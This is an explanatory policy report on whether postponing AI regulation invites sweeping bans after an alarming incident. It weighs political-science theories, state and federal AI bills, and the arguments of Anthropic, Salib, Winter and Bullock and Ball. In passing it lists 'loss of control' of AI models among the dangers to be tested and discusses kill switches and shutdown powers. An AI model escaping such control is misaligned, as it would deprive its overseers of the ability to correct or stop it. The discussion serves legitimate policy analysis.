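# Does delaying AI regulation lead to blunt bans after a crisis?

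## The claim that delay leads to bans, and how to test it

AI regulation is the laws and official orders that governments use to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Lawmakers disagree about what the rules should contain and when to write them. Some want to wait until the dangers are clearer. Others want rules soon, partly because they think a government with no rules for a technology will respond to the first frightening accident with a ban far broader than the danger warrants. The AI company Anthropic gave a similar warning in 2024.

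In this report, delay means a period in which a technology is in use or near use and the government has no rules for its hazards. A salient incident is a sudden, widely reported event that draws public and lawmakers' attention to a risk (political scientists call this a "focusing event"). A blunt ban is a prohibition that covers much more than the hazard behind it, allows few exemptions, or has no stated way to end. Its opposite is a targeted rule, whose scope, duties and exemptions are based on a stated hazard. The backlash cycle is the whole proposed sequence of delay, incident, public alarm, blunt ban and, sometimes, slow relaxation.

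The claim has four links:

1. A technology is in use, or nearly so, and the government has no suitable rules for it.
2. A salient incident raises the demand for action.
3. The government responds with a blunt ban.
4. Earlier rules would have made the response narrower.

Anyone with access to the records can check the first three, because they concern things that happened. The fourth is the hardest to show because it concerns something that did not happen, and the argument for early rules depends on it. If it is false, countries with careful rules ban things after accidents just as countries without rules do, and early rules do not protect lawmakers from a panic. Early rules may still have other benefits, such as fewer accidents, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

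### Why lawmaking comes in bursts

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives a well-known account of how a legislature that has ignored a problem for years can suddenly act on it. Kingdon describes problems, specialists' proposals, and politics, such as the national mood, as three streams that run through government side by side. Now and then the three come together and open a policy window, a short time in which a politically impossible change in the law becomes possible. Advocates who already have a proposal then attach it to the problem of the day. People who miss the opening, Kingdon wrote in a line that the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* reproduces, "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along."

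The short window matters for the fourth link because attention often moves on before anybody can draft a solution from scratch. What officials adopt therefore depends heavily on what somebody had ready. Many of the ideas that went into US aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 were in circulation before them. This gives considerable support to advocates of early rules, because a targeted rule drafted in advance will be ready when the window opens.

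But Kingdon's account does not by itself explain why delay would lead to bans. Most windows close before anyone has used them, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists among the consequences of poor agenda management that windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. On that reading, a government with nothing prepared would do nothing. The claim therefore needs a further premise, that a ban is quicker to write than a licensing scheme. This is plausible, but it is not part of Kingdon's account. Researchers also use the framework widely but loosely. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, counts 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022 and repeats an earlier review's complaint that researchers share its vocabulary but not its definitions.

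A second theory, punctuated equilibrium, attributes both the burst of policy change and the long quiet before it to a shortage of attention (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*). A government can handle thousands of issues at once if a separate community of specialists looks after each, but Congress and the president can take up only a few at a time. Within a specialist community, people bargain, established interests dampen pressure for change, and policy moves in small steps. When an issue moves beyond that community, newcomers who do not share the old assumptions get involved, small events start to have large effects, and the result can be a "massive intervention" by people who had no part in the matter before.

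Their example is crime in the United States, where federal involvement was modest until the late 1960s. Press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings then rose together as disorder broke out in many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

The numerical evidence comes from budgets. Suppose officials set each year's policy by making some small adjustment to last year's. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, write this as

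P(t) = P(t − 1) + e(t)

where P is the policy (a budget line, say) and e is a random adjustment. Collect many such adjustments and their sizes should form a bell curve. The same holds if officials watch many indicators of trouble and give each a sensible weight. Real changes in US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 look quite different: a tall spike of tiny changes, few moderate ones, and more huge ones than a bell curve allows. Jones and Baumgartner's explanation is that officials do not weigh the signs in proportion. They neglect some for years and then attend to them all at once. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters showed photographs of the abuse.

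This is good evidence that a neglected risk can bring a sudden, large response, but weak evidence that the response will be blunt. A budget series shows how much policy changed, not whether the law behind the change was narrow or sweeping. Baumgartner and Jones also caution that reaching the top of the agenda does not guarantee a major change.

Another difficulty for the fourth link is that bursts also hit policy areas with long-standing rules and specialists. Civilian nuclear power in the United States had both, but they did not prevent this. Its established circle of policymakers began to lose control of the subject when opponents replaced the image of economic progress with one of danger. A defender of early rules might answer that the existing arrangements served the industry and had stopped tracking the hazard. That may be right, but then the claim only covers early rules that are good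 and kept up to date.

Fear plays little part in either theory, but it is central to Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples of it come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, people who hear a fear voiced find it more believable and repeat it, and each repetition makes it seem better founded. Some join in because they know little and take other people's belief as evidence, while others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. A salient incident usually starts the process, and activists, companies or politicians who want a particular law can push it along.

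Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. Residents' fears reached the front pages, and in August 1978 the state declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families. President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families in May 1980, after a leaked study of chromosome damage that reviewers later discredited. Congress then passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had ever proved a significant risk to the residents.

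Superfund, however, was a clean-up law, not a ban. The Environmental Protection Agency had also been drafting an ambitious law on waste dumps before the story broke, yet Kuran and Sunstein still count the episode among their examples of costly errors. A draft law is not the same as a rule already in force, but the case hardly shows that preparation leads to restraint.

In their analysis, restrictions can also last after their original reason has weakened, because a person who comes to doubt the accepted story gains little by saying so alone. Chance matters a great deal too, since the same facts and the same psychology can produce uproar or indifference depending on the content of the first reports. This is one reason a single ban or a single calm response is poor evidence for a general claim.

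Their remedy comes close to the fourth link. They want "precommitment strategies" to protect lawmaking from short-lived pressure: peer review of the science, cost-benefit analysis, a public database on risks, and better insulation of civil servants from sudden mass demands. They outline these proposals but don't test them, and the proposals are for general institutions, not rules for one technology. They also grant that cascades can do good by drawing attention to a danger that officials had neglected, so strong action after an incident is not automatically a mistake.

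Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people's fears express their cultural values. If they are right, an early technical rule would do little to calm people who dislike the technology itself, and a sweeping ban may be what those people wanted.

### Three measures of bluntness

People can easily call any law they dislike "blunt", so the term needs measures that apply the same way to every case, and three are enough.

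- Scope compared with the hazard: how much does the ban cover that has nothing to do with the danger behind it?
- Exemptions: can anyone whose use is safe, or badly needed, carry on, and how hard is it to get permission?
- A stated way to end: does the ban lapse on a date (a sunset clause), or name a condition that would lift it?

An invented example shows how they work. Four firms run 200 delivery robots on a town's pavements, and the town has no rules for them. One wet morning a robot rolls down a steep street and breaks a man's leg. Engineers trace the fault to a brake that 30 of the robots share. The council might issue any of these orders:

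| Order | Scope compared with the hazard | Exemptions | Way to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban every self-driving machine in public places | All 200 robots, plus hospital supply carts and park mowers | None | None stated |
| Ban all delivery robots | All 200 robots, of which 30 have the brake | Medical deliveries | Lapses after 90 days |
| Ban robots with the faulty brake | The 30 robots | None needed | Ends for each robot when it passes a brake test |

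The top order is blunt on every measure, and the bottom one is a targeted rule. The middle order is blunt in scope, since 170 of the robots are sound, but it spares the most urgent use and expires automatically. Whether its scope was reasonable also depends on when the council issued it. If the engineers needed two weeks to find the fault, nobody knew on the first afternoon which robots were dangerous, so grounding all of them for a while was reasonable, but by the eightieth day it no longer was. A test should therefore measure scope against what officials could have known about the hazard at the time, and measure it again as knowledge improves. At Love Canal, some of the most frightening health figures stood for about two years before scientists discredited them, so it would be unfair to judge the officials of 1979 by what everyone knew in 1981.

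The measures can't be added into a single score, because exemptions matter a lot when the scope is wide and hardly at all when it is narrow. Some halts have no text to measure because officials decline to approve anything (a de facto moratorium). The test then has to rely on what those officials let through and what they said would change their minds.

### Why a list of bans proves little

Suppose the council chose the widest order. The first three links would then hold, because the town had no rules, an accident happened, and a blunt ban followed. To test the fourth, we would want a similar town that had licensed its robots beforehand and given an inspector the power to suspend a faulty model. The licence would look useful if the same accident there sent thirty robots to the workshop and left the rest running, but not if that council also banned them all.

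A list of bans, however long, cannot establish that delay leads to bans. Matching cases for comparison are rare, so it is easier to collect bans. Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops, the US limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research and the US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026 come to mind easily because each was a restriction. Suppose 100 towns have a robot accident, 80 without rules and 20 with them, and one town in ten in each group responds with a blunt ban. There will be 8 bans in towns without rules and 2 in towns with them. Someone who studies only the bans will find that 80 per cent of them followed delay, although the rules made no difference. Testing the claim requires comparing 8 out of 80 with 2 out of 20, which means also counting the 90 towns where an accident brought no ban.

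Kuran and Sunstein faced a version of this problem. They built their argument on three scares they chose because they considered them errors, and in a footnote they "plead guilty" to exploiting their readers' weakness for vivid examples.

Incidents that did not lead to bans are easy to find. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over rules for cleaning up spills. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose effects were hard to see, had less concrete results in an already polarised debate.

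A fair test should also include bans from outside the cycle. If a government that already has detailed rules still bans a product after an accident, that counts against the fourth link. If legislators ban something because they think it is wrong, before it has hurt anyone, neither delay nor panic explains the ban, so it doesn't support the claim.

Even a full set of cases would not easily show whether early rules lead to narrower responses, because governments do not adopt them at random. A country that regulates early may also have a trusted civil service or a public that is slower to panic, and either could make its later response narrower even without the rules. The most informative comparisons, such as those of the same technology in two countries or of one country before and after it wrote its rules, therefore hold many other factors fixed.

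## The case for making AI rules before a crisis

Advocates of early AI rules usually argue from how governments behave and rarely offer matched comparisons of early and late regulation. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *The case for targeted regulation* that governments should act within eighteen months because "dragging our feet" might bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and still fails to prevent harm.

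Anthropic saw the need for rules as urgent because AI was improving quickly. Within a year, the share of real programming problems that leading models could solve in a standard test rose from about 2 per cent to 49 per cent. In 2023 Anthropic had warned that models might pose real risks in hacking and in chemical and biological weapons within two to three years, and it now thought those risks were substantially closer. It wanted lawmakers to require companies to publish their safety policies and test results, give companies a reason to write good policies, and keep every rule as "surgical" as possible. It preferred federal law but proposed state law as a backstop because it doubted that Congress would move fast enough.

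Anthropic named no earlier technology in which delay had this effect, so its warning is only a forecast. It predicted bad regulation in general, and a hasty licensing scheme or useless paperwork would fit that prediction as well as a blunt ban would.

### What the eighteen months produced

When the period ended in April 2026, Congress had done very little about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In December 2025 the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of AI bills, was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent. Six months later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* still described "limited movement toward enacted legislation". Congress had also considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

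The states did more. California's governor signed a transparency law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, about two months after the eighteen months had ended. It is the first in the country to require annual independent audits, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. The European Union had enacted its AI Act in June 2024, before Anthropic wrote.

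Anthropic therefore got much of the transparency it had asked for but little else, and it got this by its second-choice route. About six weeks after the period ended, a US government order took two of Anthropic's models offline. The timing fits the warning, but California's law had already been in force for five months, so rules in one state did not prevent the order.

### Opposing every bill on offer

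The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks supporters of AI regulation share the blame for the lack of it. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he addresses writers who accept that AI could cause mass deaths and agree that the danger calls for targeted rules, but oppose each targeted bill that appears.

His main example is the RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025. It covered only companies that spent at least $100 million on training, and required them to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion. Critics objected that the wording was vague, that the state attorney general lacked the resources to enforce it, and that the penalties were too small for large firms and too large for small ones. Salib doesn't dispute these objections but says they apply to almost any law,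 since all laws contain vague terms and all regulators are short of resources. He argues that rejecting a bill makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to expect a legislature to offer it. Salib is sceptical of AI regulation in general and calls the average AI bill "horrible", so he expects the alternative to a decent bill to be a worse one or none.

Later events only partly support him. Congress failed to act, as he predicted. But California's governor, who vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in September 2024, signed SB 53 a year later, so the defeat of one bill did not end lawmaking. Dean Ball, one of the three critics Salib names, opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the abilities of new "reasoning" models had impressed Ball in the meantime. In New York, critics won changes without killing the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine's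 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the amendments that followed brought the bill close to California's law. Objecting to an imperfect bill can evidently improve it, at least where the legislature is willing to try again.

### Amodei's case for a testing law

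Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In June 2026 he explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he had asked for so little regulation before and why he now wanted more. In 2023 and 2024 he expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless duties and missed the real hazards. He had seen the same problem in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes its requirements for future models in advance, he writes, items that hardly matter can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out. A statute is also much harder to change than a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter ones.

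Amodei changed his request after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. He now wants a system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses to certify aircraft. Independent evaluators would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

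Amodei's version of the case is narrower than a general call for early rules, and easier to defend. He recommends collecting information early and imposing binding duties once the danger is clear. He also writes that visible risks and a "remarkable public backlash" have made politicians unusually willing to act. He is therefore asking Congress to legislate at a time of alarm, and in a 2024 statement Anthropic expected laws made in such conditions to be bad. His best defence is that much of the thinking was done before the alarm began.

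### Testing the argument premise by premise

Together, these writers and their allies rely on five premises:

- Alarming AI incidents are likely.
- Legislators draft better rules when they are calm.
- A regulator with staff and data can respond narrowly.
- Visible oversight builds public trust.
- A bill prepared in advance will be ready when a policy window opens.

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that incidents are likely. Mythos appeared about two and a half years after Anthropic's warning about hacking, within the range the company gave. The forecast for biology is less settled, since Amodei wrote in June 2026 only that such risks "may soon follow". The government may also act on an incident that injures no one, as it did with the June order, which followed worries about a vulnerability.

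Some evidence suggests that rules drafted in calm periods are narrower. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals, finds that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept this "kill switch". By September 2026, after AI companies had issued dire warnings about their own products, Congress was considering the idea. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a House bill that would require kill switches and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Alarm may have made stronger powers more attractive, although the power to shut down a dangerous model is far from a blunt ban.

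But narrower rules are not always better. New York dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, and California added one to SB 53 and then removed it. A long, quiet process gives well-organised interests time to weaken a bill, and whether the narrower law is an improvement depends on how large the danger is. Alarm can also help produce good rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI to date, though he would not pass it without changes. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her to support it.

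Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI make the fullest outside case for a capable regulator in *Radical Optionality* (2026). They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later: expert staff, reports from companies, protection for whistleblowers, and government testing of models. Building that ability takes years, so an agency cannot start after the danger is obvious. Without it, they expect "hamfisted and overly harsh regulation" once people realise how much AI will change. Their proposed reporting duties are light. Under a rule that the Biden administration drafted and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months.

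Winter and Bullock write that the better informed a government is, the less heavy-handed its emergency response "will have to be". Good information makes a narrower response possible, but officials who know exactly which model is dangerous can still choose a sweeping order because it is quicker or because voters want it. Winter and Bullock also concede that regulators who have new powers may start to see reasons to use them everywhere. They propose that elected politicians supervise the agencies and that governments begin with powers that are hard to abuse. But they also describe a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to abuse emergency powers to punish Anthropic over a contract, which suggests that political supervision is not always a safeguard.

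Bullock thinks the government was caught by surprise and had to improvise the June order using powers designed for other purposes. A shortage of information can't be the whole explanation, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, already had evaluation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The lack of a suitable legal power may have mattered more, and a testing agency would not have supplied one. It also matters which parts of government have technical expertise. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* notes that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in his first week, and recommends giving Congress and the states technical experts of their own.

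Other critics doubt that a central regulator is the right approach. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that a small set of licensed evaluators would slow the spread of defensive AI tools just when many people need them, and prefers clear rules against specific misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposals, says that most of what the proposed system would need to work does not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. Naming a regulator in a statute would not by itself enable it to tell a faulty model from a sound one.

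The premise about trust has the least support. Anthropic argued in 2024 that society will demand reassurance that AI companies keep their promises. That is plausible, but Anthropic gave no evidence that such reassurance calms people after an accident. The quality of the oversight must also matter. Bullock notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" safety document, and that in Illinois the AI companies will pay their own auditors. If an accident showed that such arrangements were ineffective, the public might well be angrier than if there had been no oversight. Disclosure can also cause alarm, as when news of Mythos's abilities changed the mood in Washington. Amodei regards such public concern as democratic accountability working properly. He may be right, but then transparency cannot be relied on to keep people calm. Also, if Kahan and colleagues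 are right that fears express cultural values, some people will distrust AI however well the government supervises it.

Legislators do reuse existing texts. New York copied much of California's SB 53, Illinois built on both laws, and parts of the Great American AI Act repeat SB 53 almost word for word. This supports Kingdon's point that officials adopt what somebody has ready. But having a text ready does not guarantee its adoption. In September 2026, Congress had several bipartisan bills to choose from while alarm was high. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on their plan for government testing (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators had another draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe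 models*).

No bill had enough support. President Trump called the issue a "hoax", and the Speaker of the House said that companies could regulate themselves. Senator John Kennedy, who was trying to pass a narrower bill for a kill switch controlled by the companies, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections. A prepared bill helps only when the people who control the agenda want to pass something. The episode also counts against the idea that panic automatically leads to prohibition, because Congress passed neither a targeted rule nor a ban, and the Speaker rejected a moratorium on AI development.

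### The charge of self-interest

Some of the best-known calls for early rules come from Anthropic, which would have to obey them, and critics suspect its motives. In November 2025 the libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other rich incumbents, because they can afford to comply and new competitors cannot.

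A company's stake in regulation does not make its arguments false, but it is a good reason to discount claims that rest on the company's word, such as its private tests of its own models, and to look closely at the rules it proposes. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay does not fit the charge of self-interest well. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would exempt small start-ups but not Anthropic. It includes options for a government agency to block Anthropic's own releases, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block anything. Anthropic also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts something at least as strong.

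It is harder to dismiss the subtler charge that a law modelled on what one company already does will cost that company less than its rivals. Anthropic described voluntary policies like its own as a "prototype" for regulation. An earlier transparency framework that Anthropic offered to legislators was the only one of the nine in the CSIS comparison without security measures, although the 2026 framework has them. However, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it asked for more detailed disclosure than the bill required.

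Companies that want no rules have interests too. Before signing the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry, the Daily Herald reported. The case for early rules also doesn't depend on Anthropic's good faith, since Salib, Winter and Bullock make it from outside the AI companies. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) counts the companies' interest in favour of early rules, because they may prefer a government that can regulate them competently if public demand for regulation surges.

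## The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston argued that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but nobody can yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many firms and users depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

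People who want to wait argue that if lawmakers can't foresee the harm, they will probably write rules against the wrong one. People who want early rules argue that a technology is harder and more expensive to control once it is entrenched, and those who warn of blunt bans add that late control will also be crude. Supporters of waiting reply that laws become entrenched too, so a mistake in an early statute may be as hard to undo as a mistake in the technology.

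### California's SB 1047

The first big fight between the two sides was over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that no publicly available model had reached, and was meant to prevent catastrophes such as an attack causing $500 million in damage. An early version would also have set up a state body to oversee the developers. The bill's supporters mostly agreed that existing models were not that dangerous, but they wanted its requirements in force before dangerous models arrived.

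Dean Ball thought this premature. In 2024 he set out his reasons in his Hyperdimensional essay *The Timing of AI Regulation*, named here with the newsletter he writes. He said he would not be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon, but he expected lawmakers to write a better bill once they had it, and he expected the federal government to do the job better than California. Anyone who thinks waiting is dangerous, he argued, has to believe three things:

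1. Models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. The dangerous models will be out of control. Their makers might publish them for anyone to download, or guard them badly. Rival developers might copy them and publish the copies, or a hostile group might build its own.
3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

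Ball found the first belief the most believable, because a modest gain in hacking skill could expose very valuable targets. He doubted the second. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can monitor use and cut off abusers, while developers that publish their models, such as Meta, test for dangerous abilities and answer to investors. A hostile government might build such a model, but the threat of a lawsuit from California's attorney general would not deter it. He rejected the third belief outright, since he had never seen American governments "more primed to regulate anything".

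The fear of waiting looks far-fetched because it requires all three beliefs to be true. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. The true figure would be higher, because a sudden leap in ability would make it more likely that developers' safeguards fail and that policymakers react too late. Even a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe would justify some precautions.

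Events have so far gone much as Ball expected. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from the start, and the government issued its order a little over two months after the announcement, so policymakers were clearly not indifferent. But the better federal bill he also expected had not become law by September.

He explained why governments would act by pointing to the pandemic, when officials took sweeping control of the economy and daily life within weeks. He wrote that when the federal government feels threatened "it tends to lash out aggressively". It could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry, to seize a laboratory's computers and even its office furniture.

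This is as good a reason to expect a blunt response as a fast one. The concession did little to weaken Ball's argument at the time, because he was answering people who feared mass casualties, and for them a clumsy response is far better than none. But it fits badly with his other prediction, that waiting would produce a law more closely tailored to the danger. Both could happen if the executive acts bluntly first and the legislature writes the careful law later, but that sequence is roughly the backlash cycle.

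### How Ball's position changed

Ball has since moved some way towards rules, though not because he changed his mind about SB 1047. In April 2025 he proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify developers who volunteered. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. He then spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan.

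By December 2025 he supported SB 53 but still wanted government to hold back from larger steps. He told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that month that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He made an exception for well-defined threats. For example, quantum computers are almost certain to break current encryption, so he thought it made sense that the US government already has standards for a replacement.

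AI in general is harder to plan for, and Ball's example was a model that keeps learning new skills after its release. Developers might achieve this by giving the model an enormous working memory, which would hardly change the governance problem. Or the model might rewrite its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, every time it does something new. That would bring very different risks, and Ball didn't want a law that assumed either version. He would bet his own money on a forecast he held with 60 or 70 per cent confidence, but he wanted more confidence than that before recommending rules for millions of people.

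He also worried about how people would use an office set up to prevent catastrophes. Teachers' unions, actors and therapists all have reasons to keep AI out of their work, and he expected them to try to use the office to do so. Nevada and Illinois had already passed laws against chatbots providing mental health services. If he is right, a targeted rule can grow into a blunt one without any accident, because groups will want to use the institution for their own ends. Advocates of early rules seldom discuss this risk, although Winter and Bullock concede it.

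In the same interview, Ball said that no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is true, but only fifteen months had passed, which is too short a time to judge a safeguard against rare disasters.

Two months later, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he still opposed government safety standards for frontier models because he thought officials could not design good ones, and he called trusting the companies "the best option on the table". But he was uneasy that nobody checked whether developers followed the safety policies California now required them to disclose. He compared this to a stock market with published accounts and no auditors. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a campaign group accused the company of breaking the California law, and there was no trusted body to settle the dispute. He thought independent verification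 would be needed within a year or two. He did not expect it to be ruinously expensive, since auditors' fees average less than 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue.

In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional in June after the order, Ball imagined a United States with a large drug industry and no drug regulator. A company releases a promising medicine, a handful of patients go to hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, an "implausibly laissez-faire" system has become so strict that it baffles the experts. Ball meant this to describe what had just happened to Anthropic. He proposed that Congress pass a law restraining both the companies and the government. The real drug regulator already works under such limits. It has to explain a refusal in writing, on grounds listed in statute, and the company can appeal.

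So Ball, a leading advocate of waiting, now argues something very close to the fourth link, that a government without rules responds more crudely than one with them. His argument carries some weight because he had argued the other side. But his own account includes another cause. The administration and Anthropic were already in a bitter dispute, and Ball thought political prejudices about the company affected how officials judged a technical question. A statute would have helped only if it could restrain officials who disliked the company. He could also fairly say that his views were consistent, because the danger was speculative in 2024 and no longer was by 2026. In any case, SB 1047 was a state bill, and no state law could have limited a federal order.

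Ball's later comments weaken the original case for waiting. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Ball's argument that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, so every week of delay is expensive. If he is right, even a short improvised ban does serious damage, whether or not the government soon relaxes it. According to the show notes for the Cognitive Revolution episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball was enthusiastic about the states as laboratories for AI law and thought that decisions by a small circle of federal officials made policy brittle. In 2024 he had wanted to leave the subject to Washington.

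In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published in November, Ball (2026) predicted that one urgent AI problem would follow another and that much AI policy would "be made amid this clamor". He now works for OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in the rules, though he writes in his own name. Waiting helps only if lawmakers get a reasonably quiet period after the evidence arrives and before they have to act, and if Ball is right, they may never get one.

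### Statutes that outlast their reasons

Legal scholars Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier (2025) make a more general case in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, one that depends less on how dangerous the next model is. They argue that lawmakers are far more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by acting late. A new statute changes how firms do business and creates compliance jobs, and the people who hold those jobs then have a reason to defend it. In a large market, its effects also reach well beyond the people who voted for it. California's fire-safety rule for furniture fabrics, for example, became in effect a national standard and spread potentially toxic flame retardants into homes across the country.

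Dickinson and Frazier give examples but don't count hasty laws against late ones, so their claim about which error is more common has the same weakness as a list of bans. Their point that laws persist is stronger, and Kuran and Sunstein's work on why people keep quiet about their doubts supports it. But laws made in a panic persist too. If a legislature will eventually pass a statute, persistence is a reason to write it under good conditions, which may be the conditions before a crisis. Dickinson and Frazier could answer that the crisis may never come, in which case a legislature that waited would have avoided both kinds of mistake.

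Invented numbers can show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose a badly aimed early statute does society 10 units of harm over its lifetime, and a blunt law passed in a panic does 40. The early statute has an even chance of being badly aimed, so passing one does 5 units of harm on average. Suppose also that there is a 60 per cent chance of a frightening incident, and that without early rules half of such incidents lead to a blunt law.

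If early rules reduce that probability from 0.5 to 0.2, the saving is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 40 = 7.2, and the early statute is worth its cost. If they reduce it only to 0.4, the saving is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.4) × 40 = 2.4, and waiting is better.

Persistence increases both the 10 and the 40, so it doesn't determine whether waiting is better. That depends on how much early rules lower the chance of a blunt response, which is the fourth link again. The sum also leaves out any accidents that early rules would prevent, which would count in favour of acting early.

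Dickinson and Frazier's second complaint is about compute thresholds, which apply rules to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Legislators chose them to catch only the very largest models. But as computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, and a law written for exceptional models comes to cover ordinary ones. The amount of computation may also be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Ball agrees, and told 80,000 Hours that such thresholds would "age really poorly", though he supported SB 53, which has one.

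The best reply is that the harm done by an outdated threshold depends on what the law requires of the companies that cross it. Requiring them to register and file a report will make some firms do unnecessary paperwork, while requiring permission before they release a model could hold back a whole industry. Newer laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also add a second test, applying their main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. However, Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden.

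Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on the common law, which judges develop case by case, rather than on new statutes. If a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood about someone, courts applying defamation law already consider whether its maker was at fault. If a self-driving machine injures someone, they already consider whether the design was defective or the operator careless. Judges can apply these standards to technologies that legislators did not foresee, and lawsuits bring out facts about what went wrong.

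The argument for relying on liability is persuasive for ordinary injuries but not for the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Ball told 80,000 Hours that the terrorist would be the one liable for a pandemic, and added sarcastically that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He thought AI companies had some responsibility to reduce well-known risks beforehand. His own 2025 proposal would also shield certified developers from lawsuits over misuse, so certification would weaken liability, another of the main alternatives to early regulation.

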